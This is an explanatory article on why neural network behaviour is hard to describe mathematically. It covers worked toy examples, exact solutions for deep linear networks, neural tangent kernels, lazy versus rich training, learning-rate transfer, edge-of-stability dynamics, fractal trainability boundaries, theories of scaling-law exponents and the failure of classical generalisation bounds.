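# Why neural network behaviour resists mathematical description, and whether future AI designs will be easier to analyse

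## What it means to describe a neural network mathematically

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph or codes that stand for words, and does arithmetic on them to produce other numbers. An automatic procedure called training finds the adjustable numbers by trial and correction on examples. Large language models such as ChatGPT are neural networks with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers.

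Anyone who has a neural network's files can write the network down exactly, as one very long formula. The formula alone is little help with the questions people ask, such as why the network gave a particular answer, how it will do on untried inputs, and whether it could ever do some particular harmful thing. Researchers have looked for more helpful descriptions for decades and have found some, mostly for small networks and for coarse properties of large ones. They disagree about how much further the search can go and whether a different AI design would make it easier.

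### A network small enough to write out

The building block of a network is the neuron, or unit. In the textbook account of Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function. The simplest such function in common use is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total as it is and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit with inputs x1 to xn therefore computes

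ReLU(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b).

The unit is "on" when the total inside the brackets is positive and "off" otherwise. Training adjusts the bias b as well as the weights, so from here on "weights" includes the bias.

One unit cannot do much. Take the task "exactly one of two": output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 if neither or both are. A single unit can only divide the plane of inputs along a straight line, and no straight line puts (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two units and a final weighted sum are enough:

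f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The weights are the ones Jurafsky and Martin print. Their version ends with a third ReLU, which doesn't change the output on these inputs. There are only four cases to check.

| x1 | x2 | First unit | Second unit | Output | On/off pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 | off, off |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 | on, off |
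| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 | on, off |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | on, on |

The formula also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, and its output depends only on the sum s = x1 + x2. When s is 0 or less, both units are off and the output is 0. When s is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and the output is s. When s is above 1, both units are on and the output is s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s. The second unit is never on while the first is off, because s would have to be both above 1 and 0 or less. So the network is equivalent to three linear formulas and a rule for choosing among them.

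*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) represents the on/off pattern of a network's units as a list of 0s and 1s, one for each unit. Once that list is fixed, any ReLU network reduces to a single linear formula. A network with n units has 2^n possible lists, which means 1,024 for ten units and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for three hundred.

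Not all of these patterns need occur. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) gives the maximum for a single layer. By its formula, twenty units that read two inputs can produce at most 211 of 1,048,576 patterns. The maximum rises with the number of inputs, and a layer of n units can produce all 2^n patterns if it has at least n inputs. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that random deep networks produce far fewer patterns on average than the maximum. Still, listing the linear pieces, which fully describes the two-unit network, is impractical for a large one.

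### Why people train networks instead of writing them

Picking weights by hand is feasible for two units but much harder for a cat detector. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) uses the example of a greyscale photograph of 50 by 50 pixels, which a computer represents as a list of 2,500 numbers between 0 and 1. A cat detector is a formula that turns this list into "cat" or "not cat". The formula is hard to write because a dark pixel near the middle means very little, since the cat may be white or the sofa black. If the cat moves three pixels to the left, the numbers all along its outline change, but the right answer stays the same. A rule about ears would need another rule for finding ears at any size and from any angle, which is the same problem as finding the cat. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) sets the same exercise with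 dogs and cats, and says its difficulty is why people invented deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

What people can do is collect photographs with the right answers attached. These are the data, and training is a search for weights that reproduce the answers. The two-unit network is small enough to follow the search by hand. Suppose the 2 in its formula is missing, and put an unknown weight c in its place:

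f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − c·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The data are the four input pairs with their correct outputs. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data, and here we use the average squared error. The network gets three of the four cases right whatever c is, because the second unit is off for those inputs. For the input (1,1), the output is 2 − c but should be 0, so the loss is (2 − c)²/4.

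Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with longer steps where the slope is steeper. The slope here is −(2 − c)/2, so with a step size of 0.5, each step moves c a quarter of the remaining distance towards 2. Starting from 0, c goes to 0.5, then 0.875, then about 1.16, and after t steps the loss is exactly (9/16)^t.

Training a real network follows the same procedure but adjusts all the weights at once. Let θ be the full list of weights, L(θ) the loss and η the step size. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one per weight. The backpropagation algorithm computes these slopes by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. The weights start as small random numbers. People choose the step size and the architecture, which is the fixed pattern of operations that uses the weights (how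 many layers, how many units in each, which nonlinear function).

### Everything is open to inspection

Simon and colleagues point out that the people who run this recipe have the architecture, the data, the loss and the learning rule in explicit form, and can record every weight and every slope at every step. They can also record the output of each internal component for any input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain with a separate electrode on each neuron, but says that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

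For Simon and colleagues, the central obstacle to a theory is therefore "not opacity, but complexity". The toy calculation suggests where the complexity comes from. When only c could change, the slope depended on c alone, and finding the answer took one line of algebra. If a second weight can also change, each slope can depend on both weights. If the weights inside the ReLUs can change too, units switch on and off for particular examples partway through training, which changes the formula for the slope. Training a large model involves billions of changing weights and data that nobody can describe in a few equations.

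This diagnosis is hopeful because complicated systems sometimes obey simple laws in bulk, as a gas does, and the paper's main argument is that training will turn out to be such a system. But the diagnosis concerns a theory of training, and it fits some other questions less well. Part of the trouble with the cat detector is that nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat, so nobody can yet prove that the detector recognises cats. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that functions that carry human meaning resist mathematical characterisation.

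### Five accounts one might want

"Understanding a network" can mean at least five things. For the two-unit network, all five are within reach.

| The account describes | A question about a cat detector | The answer for the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| How training unfolds | How low will the loss be after another million steps? | (9/16)^t after t steps, if c is the only free weight and starts at 0 |
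| How well the result generalises, that is, performs on data outside the training set | How many new photographs will it get wrong? | No new cases exist if the data hold all four 0/1 inputs |
| What algorithm it runs | By what steps does it get from pixels to "cat"? | Count the ones, then subtract twice any excess over one |
| What it provably never does | Can a change too faint to see turn "cat" into "not cat"? | It never outputs more than 1, for any real numbers as inputs |
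| What ideal it approximates | How close is it to the best guess possible from the same data? | It matches the rule "exactly one of two" on every 0/1 input |

Largely separate lines of research pursue these kinds of description. Learning mechanics, the programme that Simon and colleagues propose, mainly addresses the first. Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers trained networks to find the algorithms they use, and verification seeks guarantees. Comparisons with an ideal often use a perfect solution that no computer could run.

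Having one account does not give us the others, as even the toy example shows. If we remove (1,1) from the data and train c again, the loss is zero from the start, so the slope is zero and c never moves. That is a complete account of training, yet the output on the missing input is 2 − c, which depends entirely on the starting value of c. The same gap appears in full-size networks. Gradient descent can fit a network to randomly assigned labels, a 2016 result mentioned in the discussion under *Quick Paper Review*, a critical review of the Simon paper. Training succeeds even though the network has learned nothing that holds for new examples.

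The reviewer complains that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, let alone auditing one. This seems right, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since they expect their programme to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. Starting from the structures inside a particular network is no easier. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that structures which look important in a finished model may be vestigial, left over from an earlier stage and no longer in use. Someone with only the final weights might describe such a structure correctly without knowing why it is there.

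Researchers have measured the gap between knowing a network's algorithm and having a guarantee of its performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They worked out that each network gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number with the most weight. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

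The researchers then tried to prove that the networks' accuracy is high. Running a network on all 64^4 possible inputs, nearly 17 million, proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of their understanding of the mechanism needed only about 2^25 and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. A proof that relied more on the mechanism needed about 2^21 and guaranteed 70%. The guarantees are lower for the same networks because the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation leaves out. A short proof has to assume that these combine in the most damaging way possible, which in practice they do not.

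### What makes an account a good one

The list of a network's weights describes it as accurately as any account can, but a good account is also shorter than the thing it describes. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be as big as the world and of little use.

A description should also predict cases beyond those that suggested it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between how well an explanation fits the data used to build it and how well it predicts later data, much as engineers separate training data from test data. A description must also have consequences definite enough to be checked and found false. "Exactly one of two" meets all these requirements for the small network as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. For the input (3,3), however, the network outputs −4, which the phrase does not predict.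 A short description usually holds only within a certain range, and that range is part of the description.

Checking matters most when two accounts both look right. The University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) describe the two-unit network as "OR minus AND", where OR is 1 if at least one input is 1 and AND is 1 only if both are. This is algebraically correct, because ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) gives OR and ReLU(s − 1) gives AND. The table of five accounts instead describes the network as counting the ones and correcting the count. Both accounts give the same outputs on 0/1 inputs, so deciding between them requires looking at the individual units. On (1,1) the first unit outputs 2, which is a count, and neither unit's output is OR.

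The choice is harder with larger networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations whose mechanisms contradict each other. One of the tests they suggest for such disputes is whether an explanation is hard to vary, meaning that no small edit raises its score. The score is the logarithm of the probability the explanation gives to the observed data, minus a measure of the explanation's complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A patch to fit one awkward observation therefore raises the score only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the complexity. The result can depend on the complexity measure, because counting an explanation's entities, counting the bits in its description and finding its shortest program can rank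 the same explanations differently.

Gross and colleagues judge an explanation more concretely, by turning it into a proof and measuring how short the proof is and how close its guarantee comes to the truth. By that standard, their account of the number-picking networks was good but incomplete. Using part of it shortened the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

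## Predicting how training unfolds

Researchers usually can't find an exact formula for an ordinary network's loss, like the one for the two-unit network with a single free weight, because the ordinary network's many weights affect one another's slopes. The weights of one layer multiply the outputs of the layer before, which makes the equations nonlinear. The result also depends on hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate (the step size) and the size of the initial random weights.

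Exact solutions do exist for some simplified networks. Some averages over a real network also behave simply even though its individual weights do not.

### Two layers without the ReLU

The smallest network in which weights multiply each other takes a number x and multiplies it by w1, then by w2. Without a ReLU, the output is w1·w2·x, so the two layers can represent only what one layer could. But they train differently from one layer, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

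Suppose the right output is s times the input, and write a = w1·w2 for the strength the network has reached so far. Take the loss to be ½(s − a)². If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, gradient descent gives

τ·dw1/dt = w2(s − a) and τ·dw2/dt = w1(s − a),

where t counts steps and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Weights that start equal stay equal, so w1² and w2² both equal a. By the product rule, τ·da/dt = (w1² + w2²)(s − a), and therefore

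τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a).

A single layer would give τ·da/dt = s − a. The extra factor of a means that learning is very slow while a is close to zero, however large the error, and speeds up as a grows. Integrating the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting strength a0 to a strength a:

t = (τ/2s)·ln[a(s − a0) / (a0(s − a))].

If both components start at a0 = 0.01, the one with target s = 4 reaches half strength after (τ/8)·ln 399, or about 0.75τ. The one with target s = 1 takes (τ/2)·ln 99, or about 2.3τ. With a learning rate of 0.001, τ is 1,000 steps, and the two components develop as follows.

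| Steps | Strength of the component with target 4 | Strength of the component with target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 750 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 1,500 | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 2,300 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 | 4.00 | 0.97 |

The network almost finishes learning the strong component before it makes much progress on the weak one. Starting the weak component at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles the time it needs to reach half strength, to about 4.6τ.

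A network with many inputs and outputs has a matrix of weights in each layer. Saxe and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, to split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights line up with these patterns, each pattern follows the equation above independently. The loss then falls in stages, with long plateaus between sudden improvements, as the network learns the patterns from strongest to weakest.

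Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that broke its assumptions. It was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random initial weights, and also for a network with a nonlinear middle layer, although they warn that this second match probably depends on the task. The order of learning carries over more widely. Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones.

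### Holding the slopes fixed

A deep linear network gives up the ReLUs and keeps the multiplied weights. The opposite simplification keeps the ReLUs but treats the output as a linear function of the weights. Let θ0 be the initial weights and let ∇f(x; θ0) list how strongly the output on input x responds to each of them. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·(θ − θ0).

A linearised network is one for which this approximation is exact. Suppose its output on a training example x′ is too high by an amount e. With squared error, a step of gradient descent moves the weights by −η·e·∇f(x′; θ0), where η is the learning rate. The output on any other input x then changes by −η·e·K(x, x′), where

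K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0)·∇f(x′; θ0).

This K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For each pair of inputs, K is a number that measures how much a correction on one input shifts the output on the other. If K is large for two photographs of cats, training on one also changes the answer for the other.

As long as K stays the same, the errors on the training examples obey a linear differential equation, de/dt = −K·e, where e is now the list of all the errors and K the table of values for all pairs of examples. The errors split into independent combinations, each of which shrinks as exp(−λt) at its own rate λ. Someone who knows K and the initial outputs can therefore calculate the network's output on any input at any time, without training it. The earlier calculation with c is a small example, because that network was linear in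 its only free weight.

In a real network, K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width, where the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity. In that limit, K depends only on the depth, the choice of nonlinear function and the spread of the initial weights.

### Lazy and rich training

In a wide network, the linear approximation stays accurate throughout training because no unit has to change much. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from m units, divided by √m. This is the usual choice because a sum of m random terms of either sign typically has a size of about √m. To raise the output by 1, training needs to raise each contribution by only 1/√m, which is a thousandth if there are a million units. Changes this small hardly affect the slopes that the approximation relies on.

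Such a network can fit its training data, but it doesn't learn features. Its hidden units respond to the same patterns at the end of training as at the start, and training only changes how they are combined. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named this behaviour lazy training and showed that it is caused by the scale of the model's output rather than by width itself. If a model's output starts at zero, multiplying it by a large enough factor α makes almost any model lazy, because the weights then need to move only about 1/α.

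The remedy is to shrink the output by dividing the sum of contributions by m rather than √m. Each contribution then has to change by about 1 to raise the output by 1, however many units there are. The output starts close to zero because the random contributions nearly cancel, and the hidden units have to change substantially before it can grow. Theorists call this the rich regime. A network can stay in it even at infinite width, so the problem with the neural tangent kernel came from a particular way of taking the limit.

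Chizat and colleagues showed the difference by training a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a smaller "teacher" network with three hidden units. In a two-dimensional version with 15 training points and 20 student units, they trained the student once from small initial weights and once from large ones. Both runs reached almost zero training loss. The student's units turned until they pointed in the teacher's three directions when the initial weights were small, but barely moved when the weights were large. In a second version, with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 training points and 50 student units, the loss on new data rose with the size of the initial weights and levelled off at the loss of the linearised model.

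Chizat and colleagues also found that lazy training did worse on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a wide version of the VGG-11 network classified 89.7% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 61.7% after lazy training. A wide ResNet, another image network, scored 91.0% and 56.7%. A method that only combines random features, without learning any, scored 84.2%. These figures probably overstate how much lazy training reduces accuracy. The lazy networks classified only 55% to 61% of their training images correctly, so they failed both to fit the data and to generalise. Chizat and colleagues mention that another group's specially designed linearised network reached 77.4%, which is still well below ordinary training.

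The lazy description still has uses. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a new task, happens close to the linear regime. For training from scratch, though, the solvable theory omits what seems to make networks good. Models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights have been solved only in special cases, such as two-layer networks with particular kinds of data.

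### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The work on infinite width has had one clear practical result, which concerns how to choose the learning rate for a very large model. Training such a model many times to find a good rate is too expensive. Tuning a small model is much cheaper, but under the usual conventions the best learning rate falls as a model gets wider, so the small model's best rate is too high for the large one.

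Theorists dealt with this by writing each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, for example η = η0·(width)^k, and asking which powers keep training well behaved as the width grows. According to Simon and colleagues, every choice of powers that keeps training from either exploding or doing nothing leads to one of two limits, which correspond to lazy and rich training. The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, is the choice that gives the rich limit. Under µP, the constant η0 that works best for a narrow model should also work for a wide one. In experiments with transformers on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths under µP but gradually fell as width increased without it.

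The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It describes networks as their width goes to infinity, but transfer is useful only if the best settings stabilise at widths that people can afford to train. Research on why they stabilise at such small widths is still at an early stage. Many theorists assume that practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has made it precise, but say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that cannot be had in any other way.

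### Training at the edge of stability

The solutions so far assume that the steps are tiny, but practical steps are large enough for their size to matter. The loss L(x) = ½Sx², for example, is a valley with curvature S. Its slope is Sx, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, and x jumps from one side of the valley to the other, further out each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold for S is 200. At S = 150 each step halves the distance to the bottom, and at S = 250 each step increases it by half.

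Classical theory therefore recommends a learning rate low enough that the curvature never reaches 2/η. Neural networks don't behave as this advice assumes. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes an image network trained with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction, rose steadily and passed 200 at around step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate and the loss went up, as the simple calculation predicts. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 on its own and the oscillations died down. For the rest of the run, in a regime called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovered around 200, while the loss jumped about from step to step but fell over the long term.

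The explanation requires a term that classical analyses omit. If the valley's curvature S varies along its length, the loss is M(y) + ½S(y)x², where y is the position along the valley floor and x is the displacement across it. The slope in the y direction is then M′(y) + ½S′(y)x². Because x² is positive on both sides of the valley, the second term pushes y towards smaller S on every bounce. Wider bounces push harder, so the oscillation reduces the excess curvature that caused it.

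Cohen and colleagues derived an equation, which they call a central flow, for the average path of training rather than the individual bounces. It looks like gradient descent with infinitely small steps plus a penalty on curvature. Its predictions of the smoothed loss closely match real training runs for several architectures, including transformers, and for two other training rules that adapt their step size. It also reveals a quantity that falls smoothly even though the loss curve is jagged.

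This is probably the best example so far of a theory that makes numerical predictions about a nonlinear network that wasn't designed to be solvable. But its derivation is informal, and it covers only training in which every step uses the entire data set, whereas developers of large models use a small random batch at each step. It also doesn't explain why sharpness rises. Researchers have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for the rise in realistic ones.

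### Where training fails

If the learning rate is too high, the weights grow without limit and training fails. A simple rule separating the settings that work from those that don't would make this failure easier to predict. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped the boundary for a network with 16 hidden units and 272 weights. He gave each of the two layers its own learning rate, trained the network for every combination on a fine grid, and coloured each point according to whether training converged or diverged. He then doubled the magnification at the boundary about fifty times, until the computer's numerical precision ran out.

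The boundary never became smooth and showed new detail across more than ten powers of ten in scale, which makes it a fractal, like the edge of the Mandelbrot set. Both come from repeating one update rule and checking whether the result stays bounded. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* summarises the estimated dimensions as ranging from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2.

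Sohl-Dickstein found the same thing in all six conditions he tried, including training on a single example and training a network with no nonlinear function. The linear case doesn't contradict Saxe and colleagues, whose solution assumes steps too small to overshoot, but it shows how much their solution depends on that assumption. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reproduces the effect with a one-weight loss by adding a ripple large enough to make the loss non-convex. It concludes that a theory of when such boundaries appear is still missing. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports fractal-like boundaries for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots.

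Close to such a boundary, two learning rates that agree to many decimal places can give opposite results, and the only way to find out which result each gives is to run the training. The finding does not imply the same sensitivity far from the boundary. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to magnify, and he notes that parts of the boundary are not fractal, for instance where the first layer's learning rate is so small that only the last layer trains. The finding matters in practice because the best settings are usually near the edge of instability, so automatic searches for good settings end up there.

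### Scaling laws and their exponents

The most useful regularity in training is one that people found by measurement. As developers add training data, weights or computing power, the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. For data the curve has the form

L(D) = L∞ + c/D^α,

where D is the amount of data, L∞ is the loss that no amount of data would remove, and c and α are constants. Developers fit the constants on small training runs and use the curve to plan large ones. The exponent α matters most in the long run. If it is 1/3, halving the removable part of the loss takes 8 times as much data. If it is 0.14, halving takes about 140 times as much.

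Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the curve has this form or what sets the exponent. They consider predicting exponents from first principles a decisive test for any theory of scaling. Several attempts at this appeared in 2026.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the exponent for data from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens (words or pieces of words) fades with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as the number n of preceding tokens seen increases, which they describe as n^(−γ).

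A sample of D tokens contains random noise of about 1/√D, so a network can detect a link at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this noise. The furthest distance it can use therefore grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance well, the removable loss is the uncertainty that remains at that distance, which gives α = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the prediction is 0.141. Both agreed well with the losses of transformers trained on different amounts of the same text. The researchers did not adjust any constants to make the curves fit, but they did measure γ from the losses of trained networks, because counting long sequences directly would take far too much text. They found the same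 γ with different architectures. The distances involved were only a few tens of tokens, so it is not yet known whether the formula holds for models that process hundreds of thousands of tokens at a time.

Liu and Gore (2026) propose a rival theory in which the exponents don't depend on the text. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they argue that the removable loss has three parts, which shrink as 1/(training time)^(1/3), 1/width and 1/depth. They attribute the first to softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, because it makes the slopes fade as predictions become more confident. They attribute the second to interference between features, since a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and the third to many layers doing similar work, so that their errors average out. The number of weights grows as width² times depth, so if width and depth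 grow together, the removable loss falls as 1/(number of weights)^(1/3). If developers divide computing power optimally between model size and data, the removable loss falls as 1/(computing power)^(1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the computing power.

The evidence is strongest for training time. Liu and Gore let the exponent vary in fits to four models from Pythia, a public family of language models, and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. Their fit for width and depth is a weak test because it estimates three constants from six Pythia models, and they acknowledge that it is less conclusive. Data from two other model families fit the same formula.

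Cagnetta and colleagues predict that changing the text changes the exponent, whereas Liu and Gore predict that it changes only the constants in front. Liu and Gore suggest that each theory may hold at a different stage of training, with the text setting the exponent early and softmax setting it later. That is possible, but it requires explaining when the first stage gives way to the second, which neither theory does.

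Other researchers have studied simpler versions of the problem. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects scaling laws to older statistical laws of language, starting with Zipf's law, which describes how often common and rare words occur. It does not explain why the uncertainty of text follows a power law. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) solve a toy language model that predicts each word from the one before it. Their predicted curves closely match experiments on real text, but Enoch and Dohmatob too describe first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings.

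### The argument over learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues treat these results as the beginnings of a single science, learning mechanics. Their evidence is that some cases can be solved, that networks become easier to analyse in infinite limits, that some averages follow simple laws, that theorists can separate hyperparameters from the rest of training, and that different networks often end up with similar internal representations. They argue that physics developed in much the same way, since Kepler's and Boyle's laws were known long before anyone could derive them. They list ten open problems, including the scaling exponents and the removal of all hyperparameters, and expect solutions within a decade.

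Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that it has supplied new phenomena to explain and many new researchers, and that other major sciences also took decades. *Quick Paper Review* accepts this reply but notes that the theory of 2016 also had plenty of sophisticated mathematics, most of which turned out to be irrelevant. Sophistication is therefore poor evidence of progress. Successful numerical predictions are better evidence, and the central flows and the work of Cagnetta and colleagues provide some.

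Another objection is that the systems theorists understand are much simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models will take a long time, and base their case on "local theories" that help with one part of the job, such as µP and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data. The reviewer finds these applications weak, with µP the main exception, and argues that even µP's rules can be found by experiment or derived from a toy model of a multi-layer linear network. The reviewer also reports hearing from deep learning engineers that academic theories of this kind have not been useful for language models, but this is one person's account of private conversations. The point about toy models is easier to check, but it also partly supports Simon and colleagues, who count solvable toy models as part of learning mechanics.

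Another objection is that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that equations for weights are the wrong level at which to study it. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology, and expect all three to be necessary. The comparison supports dividing the work this way, but it doesn't guarantee that learning mechanics will help the other two. The reviewer notes that toy models of how networks pack in many features, which need far less mathematics, have already led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses. One commenter thinks the theory's failure to connect with the largest models shows that researchers need a theory of data. The reviewer responds by asking why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists in either the data or the learning process.

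A final objection is that AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight of AI requires a theory people can follow. The reviewer considers this their weakest reply, mainly because of doubts about how useful current work is. The forecast about breakthroughs is also open to doubt, since it depends on how fast AI improves. The oversight argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because people supervising AI would need a theory they can understand even if an AI had discovered it.

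## Predicting performance on new data

A theory of training can predict how fast a network's loss falls, but a network with zero training loss may do badly on new examples. People who use a cat detector care about its true error, the fraction of new photographs it will get wrong, but they can only measure its error on photographs they already have. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that limits the difference between these two errors.

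### The simplest guarantee

Suppose someone fixes a model before looking at any data, then tests it on n examples drawn independently from the same source as the cases it will handle later. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). With 50,000 examples, one can be 95% confident that the true error is no more than 0.55 percentage points above the measured one.

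Training breaks the condition that the model came first. It searches a large set H of possible models for one that does well on these particular examples, and it may pick a bad model that happened to be lucky. The remedy is to add up the chance of a misleading result over every model in H, which gives at most |H|·exp(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of models. Setting this total equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

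true error − training error ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

This holds for all the models in H at once, so it doesn't matter how training chooses among them.

A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11.1 million. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 10.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless, or "vacuous" as theorists call it. If a code chosen before training describes the trained network in only 2,000 bits, ln|H| is about 1,386 and the bound is about 0.12, so a network with 3% training error has a true error of at most 15%. The bound drops below 1 when the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, the size of 9,000 weights.

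*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews subtler measures than |H| from classical statistical learning theory. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of models can label in every possible way. A guarantee that covers every model in the set, whatever the source of the data, exists only if this number is finite, and smaller numbers give stronger guarantees. The number of weights can be a poor substitute for the VC dimension, which is infinite for a family of sine curves with one adjustable number. For neural networks, however, the VC dimension grows with the number of weights, so it gives vacuous bounds too.

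### Networks that fit random labels

For years it was possible to hope that such bounds were merely loose. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that the problem was worse than that. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once after replacing every label with a random choice from the ten classes. They kept the images, the architecture and the training settings the same. These are the results for a version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights:

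| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Networks also fitted labels attached to pure noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples, each consisting of d numbers. About 103,000 weights would therefore be enough for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

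The runs in the table used no regularisation (additions to training that discourage overfitting). Turning on two common kinds raised test accuracy with true labels to 89.05%. Regularisation therefore helped, but it did not account for most of the network's ability to generalise.

Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples has the same value for both rows of the table. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least about 0.9, which is too large to be useful for the true labels. This rules out the VC dimension as an explanation. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels, and uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change the result, whatever the labels are.

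### Bounds that get worse with more data

Theorists responded by restricting H to the networks that gradient descent tends to find, such as those whose weights stay close to their initial values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two leading bounds of this kind on five-layer networks that read handwritten digits. As the number of training examples m increased, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times the data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but made the bounds almost five times as large. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

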